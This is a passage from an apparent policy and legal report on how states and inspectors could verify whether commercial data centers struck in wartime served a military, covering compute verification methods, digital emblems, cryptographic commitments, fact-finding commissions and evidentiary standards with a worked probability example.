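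Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adding a second, secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. They suggest that rival states could design the processor together, or that each could supply its own and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. This is also still mainly a proposal.

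### Repeating part of the work

Shavit's plan to retrain from saved records has developed into a method called partial re-computation. The operator saves the program, the data and, at regular intervals, a copy of the model. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculations from the copy saved at the start of each, and check that the result approximately matches the next copy. They can also regenerate a sample of the answers a finished model gave its users.

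If an operator had invented a tenth of its intervals, inspectors who repeated 30 of them would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one invented interval (1 − 0.9³⁰), though they would still have to recognize it. A determined operator might construct records that pass the test even though the work never took place, and Baker and colleagues list better checks against such records among the unsolved problems.

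Re-computation exposes more information than any other technical method, because it requires the program, the data and the model. Baker and colleagues therefore propose trusted clusters, in which the inspectors supply and control the computers while the operator guards the room and limits the information that leaves it. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order."

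Inspectors who were allowed to examine the data could learn something about what a facility is used for. Thousands of photographs of tanks, labeled by type, would be good evidence that a model had a military use. But the inspectors would then see the material that an army most wants to keep secret.

### Inspectors in the building

Managed access means the host and the inspectors agree beforehand on what the inspectors may see and how the host will protect everything else. At a shared data center, the operator might give inspectors a list of customers with numbers in place of names. The inspectors would pick some numbers at random and read those customers' contracts and billing records. Staff would accompany them, cover other customers' screens, and let them take away only the answers to agreed questions.

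*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections like these as "currently deployable," but they need many people and can't monitor a site continuously. The most demanding audits, which involve short-notice visits and destructive tests on samples of hardware, are not yet feasible.

Inspecting a random sample of servers is more likely to catch a large violation than a small one. If inspectors examine a fraction *p* of the servers and an army is using *n* of them, the chance of examining at least one of the army's is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie use this formula for tampered chips. If inspectors examine one server in 100, they have a 63% chance of reaching at least one of the army's when it uses 100 servers, but less than a 10% chance when it uses ten. In either case, they must also recognize what the server is being used for.

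Interviews and whistleblower protections may reveal what a sample misses. They are relatively cheap, require no new equipment, and work best on big projects, which many people know about. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. But an army that runs a finished model on a few servers can restrict the secret to a handful of people, who may not include the data center's staff.

Most of these methods work only if somebody sets them up before the strike. Afterwards, a reviewer can use only the records that survive, so an operator that expected to need its records would have to keep copies in another building.

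### For whom and to what end

Suppose a hospital and an army each train an image-recognition model in the same data center. The models are the same size and use the same number of chips, but the hospital's finds tumors and the army's finds tanks.

| Method | What would differ between the two |
| --- | --- |
| Satellite images and chip counts | Nothing |
| Power readings | Little or nothing |
| Network monitoring | Perhaps the addresses; the contents too, if inspectors may read them |
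| Attestation | The fingerprints, which mean nothing until somebody examines the files behind them |
| Partial re-computation | The training images, if inspectors may look at them |
| On-site inspection | Perhaps the contracts, the locks and the people allowed in |

The methods that expose the least about a customer measure how much computing the customer did or what type. The legal question is who the work was for and what its purpose was, and answering that usually requires reading files or contracts.

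No existing instrument detects whether an AI model is military, so nuclear inspectors have sometimes had an easier task than AI inspectors would. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, and a treaty banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the two missiles had different warhead configurations, and that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check.

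Better hardware does not solve this. Aarne and Petrie consider whether a chip could detect military use and shut itself down. They conclude that it would be hard for the chip to detect even whether it was controlling a drone, and harder to detect whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

Inspectors could easily tell a model trained to recognize tanks from one trained to recognize tumors, because the training images would show the military use. But if an army and a bank use the same commercial language model, the program and the model are identical, and only the users' questions differ. Inspectors would have to read the questions or identify who had asked them.

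Another obstacle is that military models may be small. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could limit military models by restricting their training data, for example by banning training on weapons data. But they add that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military tasks. Their methods are for computing that uses thousands of chips for months, so a verification system could work as designed and still miss a model that chooses targets.

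### Ways to identify the customer

If an army did all its AI work in its own buildings, outsiders would know whom those buildings served without reading any files. Aarne and Petrie imagine military data centers that have no outside connection and release only short, verifiable statements that the army is complying with a rule.

Separate sites would not prove that every other data center was civilian, because the army could also rent machines elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if a data center has verifiable records of nearly all its significant work, its operator can credibly claim that it did no other significant work. But in a building with 10,000 chips, records that account for 97% of the computing leave the equivalent of 300 chips unexplained, which is probably plenty for an army to analyze drone footage.

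Customers could sign declarations that they are not working for an armed force. A digital signature proves who made the declaration and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. A subcontractor several steps removed from the armed force might sign in good faith and be wrong.

One method is to check declarations against other records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. Existing tools would allow these audits, but export authorities don't yet do them. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a customer's stated activity makes sense, for example when an AI company claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Such checks might expose a tiny design firm that rents 500 chips, but an army working through a large, ordinary software company would arouse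 less suspicion.

The third option is to confine declared military work to certain machines and have an auditor confirm that it stays there. The auditor would check the cables, access lists and encryption keys, and could use attestation to confirm which software was running. A competent audit would be good evidence of which machines served the army. That would matter under the ICRC's view of shared buildings, but most lawyers would still treat the whole building as a military objective, and the audit would support the enemy's case by confirming that military work was done there.

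Together these measures would work fairly well where the army admits to being a customer, because an outsider could confirm the admission and learn the extent of the military use. They would work much less well where the army hides its use. An operator could show that its declared customers were civilian and that it had little unexplained computing. This would be useful evidence against a claim that the building was a major military computing center, but it would do little to rebut a claim that one rented rack was running targeting software.

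### The digital emblem

Hospitals identify themselves differently, by displaying an emblem. For more than 160 years, armies have recognized the red cross and its sister emblems as signs that they must not attack the people or objects displaying them. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes a digital emblem that would mark the computer systems of hospitals and humanitarian organizations in the same way, so that a military unit planning a cyber operation could see that the law protects them.

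After nearly four years of consultations, the ICRC chose a design called ADEM (Authentic Digital Emblem), which would attach to networked equipment. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, specifies the emblem's format and a system for deciding whether to trust it.

No finished standard for digital emblems exists yet. In June 2026, Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues were still drafting the requirements that a technical design must meet (*Digital Emblems*, 2026). The ICRC launched the second phase of the Digital Emblem Project in Geneva on 9 July (Order of Malta, *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II*, 2026). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, plans a technical report for January 2028 (ITU, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*).

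A general data center could not use the emblem merely because it was civilian. The red cross signals the special protection that the law gives to medical and certain humanitarian work. Ordinary civilian objects, such as banks, are protected without a sign, so the absence of an emblem is not evidence of military use. IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the charter of the group writing the standard, also mentions the Blue Shield, which marks cultural property, and allows for emblems under other laws or agreements. States could therefore agree on an emblem for civilian data centers, but somebody would have to verify that each data center qualified for it, which raises the difficulties already described.

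If a hospital rented servers in a commercial data center, the emblem could mark the hospital's systems but not other tenants' systems or the whole building. Someone planning a missile strike would also need to know which building held the marked systems, and a cloud provider might move them. The emblem would still warn an attacker of the harm to expect, like the notices that Hickey and colleagues recommend.

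### A fingerprint of the target file

The fingerprinting technique that inspectors could use to check training records, called a cryptographic commitment, could also protect evidence of what an attacker knew. Applying it to a target file is this report's illustration, based on its use for AI records.

A fingerprint function turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing one letter of the file produces a very different code. SHA-256, a common fingerprint function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its code, or to make two different files with the same code.

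Suppose a state is about to bomb a data center that it believes is running an army's targeting software:

1. Officers put the intelligence reports, the images, the estimate of civilian harm and the commander's written reasons into one file.
2. They add a long random number, so that nobody can discover the contents by guessing likely files and comparing the codes.
3. At the time of the strike, the state publishes the code somewhere it cannot later alter, such as a newspaper. The file stays secret.
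4. Two years later, the state gives the file and the random number to a judge or a cleared reviewer, who computes the code again.

If the codes match, the file hasn't changed since the state published the code. If an officer has since changed "the army may be using this site" to "the army is using this site," the codes won't match. The task force that bombed the cotton gin near Raqqa later replaced its original justification with one about ISIS's cotton revenue. If it had published a code for its file before the strike, a reviewer could have established which justification came first.

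A commitment proves that a file existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since, but not that it is true or complete. A state can compute a valid code from an informant's false report, or from a file after somebody has removed the one report that contradicted the rest. A state might also publish codes for several files with different justifications and later produce whichever suited it best. A rule of one numbered code per strike would prevent that. Omissions are harder to prevent, though an army's computers could compute a code for every intelligence report on arrival, so that a missing report would leave a code with no matching file.

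A data center's owner could do the same with its customer records by publishing a code every night. After a strike, a reviewer could tell whether the owner had deleted a military customer from the previous day's list, provided the customer had been listed under its real name.

Publishing a code takes almost no effort and reveals no intelligence, so secrecy is a poor reason to refuse. But a state that publishes a code does not have to show the file to anyone, and until a reviewer sees it, the public knows only that the state had a file.

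## Evidentiary standards that could apply to strikes on AI facilities

States must already investigate some of their own strikes, but they do not have to show outsiders the investigation file. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people accused of grave breaches, the most serious violations the treaties define, and bring them before a court. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, states must also investigate any alleged war crime by their own nationals or armed forces.

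The customary duty is more useful for data centers. Under Protocol I, an unlawful attack of this kind is a grave breach only if it is willful and causes death or serious injury. Deliberately burning down an empty civilian data center would not be a grave breach, but it would still be a war crime.

A burned building does not by itself trigger either duty, because it may have been a lawful target. Zelensky's remark after the Sasovo strike is a better reason to investigate, because the motive he gave, retaliation, could not make the data center a military objective. Ukraine could have someone outside the responsible unit compare the remark with the target file, and would not have to publish anything.

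In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss law institute, published *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*. Under these guidelines, armed forces should record their operations, report incidents and assess each one. Reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime call for a criminal investigation, while an administrative inquiry may be enough for other violations. Investigators should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt, and as open as circumstances allow. The guidelines combine existing law with good practice and are not themselves legally binding.

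### The Fact-Finding Commission

According to Braverman's *Fact-Finding in International Law and the Role of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2026), the Commission is the only standing body with authority to investigate alleged violations of the law of armed conflict. Article 90 of Protocol I allows it to inquire into grave breaches and "other serious violation[s]," which could include an attack on a civilian data center that killed nobody. It can also use its good offices, meaning diplomatic help, to restore respect for the rules.

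A state can accept in advance the Commission's authority to inquire, but its acceptance applies only to conflicts with other states that have also accepted. Otherwise, one party to the conflict has to request an inquiry and the others have to consent. Ukraine accepted in 1990 and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019, so Ukraine cannot force an inquiry into the strike on De Novo. The United States and Iran never ratified the protocol, so an inquiry into strikes between them would need both governments' agreement.

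Under the treaty, a state accepts the Commission's competence only "in relation to any other High Contracting Party accepting the same obligation." This wording counts against Braverman's claim that a state that has not accepted the Commission's competence could still bring it in against one that has, without further consent. If she were right, Russia could demand an inquiry into the Yandex strikes while refusing one into its own strikes.

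The Commission has said since it was established in 1992 that it would also act in civil wars if the parties agreed, according to ICRC's *The Independent Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2018). It has carried out two missions, one for an international organization and one for a government, neither of which was a party to the fighting. It did not have every party's consent in either case, and it classed both as good offices.

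The first concerned an explosion on 23 April 2017 in eastern Ukraine, which killed a paramedic on an Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) patrol. The OSCE asked the Commission to establish the facts but not criminal responsibility. Investigators examined the vehicle and the site, interviewed witnesses and concluded that the most likely cause was a Russian-made anti-tank mine, probably only a day or two old. The patrol was probably not the intended target, because it seldom used the track and had chosen the route at the last minute. But civilians often drove there, so laying the mine was unlawful whoever it was meant for. The OSCE published these findings in its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Independent Forensic Investigation*. The full report is confidential, and Braverman could not obtain it.

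The second mission followed an Israeli strike in Gaza on 1 April 2024 that killed seven people working with the charity World Central Kitchen. The Commission offered its help to the victims' governments, and Poland accepted. The Commission delivered a confidential report on 18 October 2024, according to the Polish government's *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission to the Government* (2025).

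Whether the Commission may work this way is disputed. It can argue that Article 90 requires consent to "enquire" but not to "facilitate" respect for the law. UN General Assembly resolutions support this argument, since they have listed the two functions separately since 2004 and later welcomed the 2017 mission. But under the Commission's own rules, it considers good offices after an inquiry. The states that negotiated the protocol also argued bitterly over compulsory inquiries, and the consent rule was their compromise. Braverman thinks the Commission can continue because nobody is likely to overrule it.

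If she is right, a government whose hospitals lost their records in a strike on a foreign data center might ask for a mission, even if it had no part in the war. But a mission that can proceed without the attacker's consent does not automatically get access to the attacker's file. Braverman argues that parties share more of what they knew beforehand if they are sure the report will stay confidential. This is plausible, but the two missions are weak evidence for it because they went ahead without the agreement of Russia and Israel.

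UN human rights bodies seldom wait for a state's consent to investigate. Braverman counts 79 UN commissions of inquiry since 1963, and only five had the express consent of the state concerned. One of the commissions concluded from the type, number and spread of munitions that Russia had made indiscriminate attacks in Chernihiv in 2022. Braverman objects that the commission had not seen what the Russian military knew, so Russia might still show that the military advantage outweighed the harm. Her objection would matter for proportionality, but it would not excuse an attack with weapons that the attacker could not aim at a specific target.

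### A public statement of the reasons

The law leaves a wide gap between investigating in secret and publishing everything. An attacker could fill part of it with a short public statement that covered:

- which armed force or agency was using the building, and for what military function;
- whether that use was current or planned;
- what types of evidence supported the claim, and when someone last checked them;
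- what civilian services the attacker expected to interrupt.

For example, a government might announce that an enemy air force was running targeting software at the site, that intercepts and two independent informants supported this, and that analysts had checked it the day before. The statement would not include the intercepts or identify the informants.

Russia's claims about Ukrainian data centers cover only the first item. Hickey and colleagues report a more specific Iranian claim than the one on state television, that the US military used the Amazon sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. That claim also covers the first item, and it doesn't indicate how Iran knew.

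A government can still lie in all four lines, but a detailed statement gives investigators more to test, as the Pentagon found after it said that the car in Kabul had contained explosives. The detail also makes it harder for the government to change its justification later. However, naming even the type of evidence can reveal its source. If only three people knew where the software was running, the word "informant" might get one of them killed. In such a case, the attacker could leave the type out of the statement and disclose it privately to a reviewer.

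Recordings differ from other evidence because attackers often already have them. In *Show Us the Films* (2012), the legal scholar Eliav Lieblich considers whether international law obliges states to disclose what advanced weapon systems record. Governments can reasonably argue that releasing footage reveals what their cameras can detect. That argument is weaker when they publish clips from the same cameras to advertise strikes as successes, as the US-led coalition did with the bombing of Basim Razzo's house.

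Full footage of a strike on a data center would be most useful for assessing the attacker's precautions. It might show a night shift arriving, or how long the attacker watched the building before the strike. It would reveal almost nothing about the military use of the servers.

### Confidential disclosure

A cleared reviewer can examine the intelligence itself. The easiest reviewer to arrange is someone within the attacking state, such as an inspector general or a retired judge, who could borrow the procedures courts use for closed evidence. But the public then has to trust a person the attacker chose.

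The attacker can instead show its evidence to an ally or to a government whose citizens died. Australia lost a citizen in the World Central Kitchen strike and appointed a special adviser, who published his findings in the government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). According to JNS's *Australian probe finds Israel didn't target World Central Kitchen workers in Gaza*, he attributed the strike to mistaken identification and called Israel's investigation "timely, appropriate and, with some exceptions, sufficient."

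Poland was less satisfied. In October 2025 its deputy foreign minister said the government could not establish more facts because Israel was not cooperating, and a report that the state had commissioned was still classified (Polskie Radio's *Poland says Israel not cooperating in probe of Polish volunteer's death* (2025)). In August 2026, more than two years after the strike, Poland learned that Israel's military authorities had discontinued their investigation. It summoned the Israeli ambassador, and regional prosecutors in Przemyśl have conducted their own investigation, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026).

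Readers can challenge the Australian adviser's conclusions, but not a report that Poland keeps secret, however good it is. The 2017 mission offers a compromise by pairing a confidential report with a public summary of its findings. A summary about a data center could state, without naming a source, whether the building served an army, whether the attacker had evidence of that before the strike, how old the evidence was, and whether the reviewers saw the whole file.

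An international panel could do this more independently than a domestic reviewer, if the attacker gave it access. Braverman credits the Commission's work in Ukraine to its members' legal knowledge and forensic and ballistic skills. A panel on data centers would also need people who can read a cloud provider's records. Critics complain that UN inquiries amount to "adjudication without adjudication," which is another reason to report the facts separately from any legal conclusion.

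### Delayed release

Some secrets in a target file soon stop being sensitive. A workload can move within hours, so its location last year may no longer be useful to the enemy. How the attacker learned the location may stay sensitive for decades, especially if an informant still works for the cloud provider. A government could therefore release the target's military function after a few months, the dates and its estimate of civilian harm after a year or two, and the sources only when doing so would put nobody at risk.

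The attacker should not decide alone how long to withhold its evidence. Israel took almost 11 years to acknowledge destroying the Syrian reactor, and Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the report on the Minab school until after an election. An independent reviewer could set the release date soon after the strike and require specific reasons for any extension. A cryptographic commitment could show that nobody had rewritten the evidence file in the meantime.

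Even a prompt release of the evidence would usually come too late to affect the next strike in the same campaign. Ukraine hit its second and third Yandex sites within three days of the first. While a campaign continues, a brief statement or a confidential review is more useful, and outsiders can check whether it was honest once the evidence is released.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Article 52(3) requires an attacker to presume, when in doubt before an attack, that a normally civilian object is civilian. This presumption does not settle whether the attacker must later prove in court that a data center was serving an army. In the Oil Platforms case, the attacker had the burden of proof because it was pleading self-defense. In Corfu Channel, the judges drew inferences in Britain's favor without moving the burden to Albania.

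Almost every commercial data center serves civilians, including those that also serve armies. If the attacker had to prove military use once the injured state showed that a site served civilians, the burden would therefore fall on the attacker in almost every strike on a commercial data center. An army could exploit this rule by hiding its software among hospital records, where the attacker might be unable to prove it was there.

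A fairer rule would require each side to produce the evidence it controls. The injured state would present customer records and let an independent auditor account for nearly all the computing at the site. If the auditor found no military work, that finding would stand unless the attacker produced credible evidence to the contrary, in closed session if necessary. If the injured state refused the audit, the burden of proof would not shift. Owners could prepare by publicizing their sites' civilian functions and labeling military workloads, as Hickey and colleagues advise.

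Even this rule could apply only to claims between states or claims for compensation. The Rome Statute gives a defendant before the International Criminal Court the right not to face "any reversal of the burden of proof," so a commander on trial there does not have to prove that the building was military.

### The objections of governments

Governments' strongest objection to sharing evidence is that it could expose their sources and methods. Confidential review answers most of this objection, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and reviewers may need to know exactly where a report came from to judge it. If two reports come from the same informant, a summary that disguises their origin could hide their most important weakness, that they are not independent.

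Disclosing the evidence for a strike may help the enemy. An army whose data center burned down knows what it lost, but not how much the attacker knew. If the attacker says it hit the only site running a model, and a copy is running elsewhere, the enemy learns that the attacker doesn't know about the copy. This is a good reason to delay releasing the details, but not to withhold the fact that the site had a military user, which the enemy already knows if the claim is true.

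Disclosure might also hurt open societies more than closed ones. Marchant notes that the US freedom of information law has led agencies to set up electronic reading rooms that researchers anywhere can use. Critics can search these for evidence of American mistakes, but they have less to quote from a government that releases nothing. Ukraine could similarly argue that the Fact-Finding Commission exposes it to more scrutiny than Russia, because Ukraine accepts the Commission's authority and Russia does not.

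That asymmetry is real, but it depends partly on how outsiders treat silence. They could give more credence to a government's claim that it made no errors if it has published errors before, and ask the same questions of a government that has published nothing. That credence should be limited because, as Marchant points out, outsiders cannot know how much a government still withholds. She also argues for openness because customary law develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires, so secrecy about how they verify targets keeps the law vague.

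### Which parts are law

Most of these ideas bind nobody. The last row lists this report's own synthesis.

| Element | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Investigating suspected war crimes | Law |
| Presuming before an attack that a doubtful, normally civilian object is civilian | Law for parties to Protocol I; experts disagree about custom |
| Inquiry by the Fact-Finding Commission | Law, if both states have accepted its authority or consent |
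| Good-offices missions without every party's consent | The Commission's practice, on a disputed reading of Article 90 |
| How to conduct an investigation | The 2019 guidelines, partly law and partly good practice |
| Publicizing civilian use and labeling workloads | Proposals by Hickey and colleagues |
| More openness about targeting standards | Proposal by Marchant |
| The four-part statement, staged release, the audit-based burden rule and the calculation below | This report's synthesis |

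### How much each kind of evidence adds

A calculation with invented numbers can show why an unsupported claim should change an outsider's mind so little. Suppose 5% of commercial data centers serve an army, so the odds that a given site does are 1 to 19. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by a ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the site served an army than if it did not.

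| Evidence, added in order | Ratio | Odds of military use | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| A bare official claim | 2 | 2 to 19 | About 10% |
| A contract record for that site | 5 | 10 to 19 | About 34% |
| An audited workload record | 20 | 200 to 19 | About 91% |

To illustrate the first step, suppose that 50 of 1,000 sites serve an army. If the attacker would claim military use at 80% of those sites and at 40% of the other 950, it would make 40 true claims and 380 false ones. Only about one claim in ten would be true, even though the attacker would be twice as likely to make the claim about a military site.

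The ratio for an official claim depends on the government. A ministry that would describe any building it hit as military has a ratio of 1, so its claim leaves the probability at 5%. The starting figure is also debatable, because attackers do not choose targets at random. If a government usually selects its targets carefully, the strike itself is evidence about the site. An outsider who raises the starting figure for that reason must not count the government's care again when judging its claim.

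Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the site was military, one piece does not make another more likely. In practice, they often aren't independent. If the ministry based its claim on the contract, the claim and the contract are partly the same evidence. If the auditor copied the customer's description from the contract without examining the workload, the audit adds nothing and the probability stays at 34%. If the audit was partly independent, it might deserve a ratio of 3 instead of 20, which would give a probability of about 61%.

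### What silence adds

Suppose an attacker claims without evidence that the site was military, which brings the probability that it was to about 10%, and then releases nothing more. If the site was civilian, the attacker has no genuine record to show and always stays silent. If it was military, the attacker has a record but withholds it 80% of the time to protect its sources. Silence is almost as likely in either case, so the probability falls only to about 8%.

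If the attacker could show the record safely to a reviewer it trusted, it might withhold a genuine one only 20% of the time. Silence would then reduce the probability to about 2%. An attacker's refusal to use a confidential channel would therefore be informative if the channel was safe. But outsiders should be slow to treat a refusal as a confession, because they often can't tell whether the channel was safe, and an attacker might also refuse on principle.

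### What the evidence is for

How sure someone must be depends on what they plan to do with the answer. Imprisoning someone requires more certainty than criticizing them in a newspaper, because a mistake is harder to undo. The table shows what the first and last results of the example would mean for four purposes.

| Purpose | What it requires | After a bare claim (10% military) | After an audited record (91% military) |
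| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public criticism | A fair account of what is known | Critics can say the claim is unsupported and demand evidence | Critics should stop calling the site civilian but can still ask about civilian harm |
| Sanctions | Whatever the sanctioning state's law requires | May support sanctions, especially if the attacker has hit several such sites | Little basis for sanctions over the choice of target |
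| State responsibility | Evidence that convinces the judges, and more for graver charges | Whoever has the burden of proof may lose | The attacker has a strong case on the target |
| Criminal trial | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, including of the accused's knowledge or intent | Not enough to convict | Acquittal likely on a charge of attacking a civilian object |

Sanctions can rest on quite weak evidence. British ministers, for instance, need only reasonable grounds to suspect that a person was involved in the conduct being sanctioned. They can lift sanctions later, but a company may not recover from the damage.

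The 90% probability that the building was civilian comes almost entirely from the assumption that 95% of data centers are civilian. A judge would want evidence about this particular building, even if 90% looks close to what a criminal court requires. The prosecutor would also have to prove what the commander knew or intended, which the calculation does not address.

For the same reason, the 91% would not clear the attacker completely. If the auditor obtained the workload record a month after the strike, the attacker would still have to show that it had done everything feasible to verify the target beforehand.
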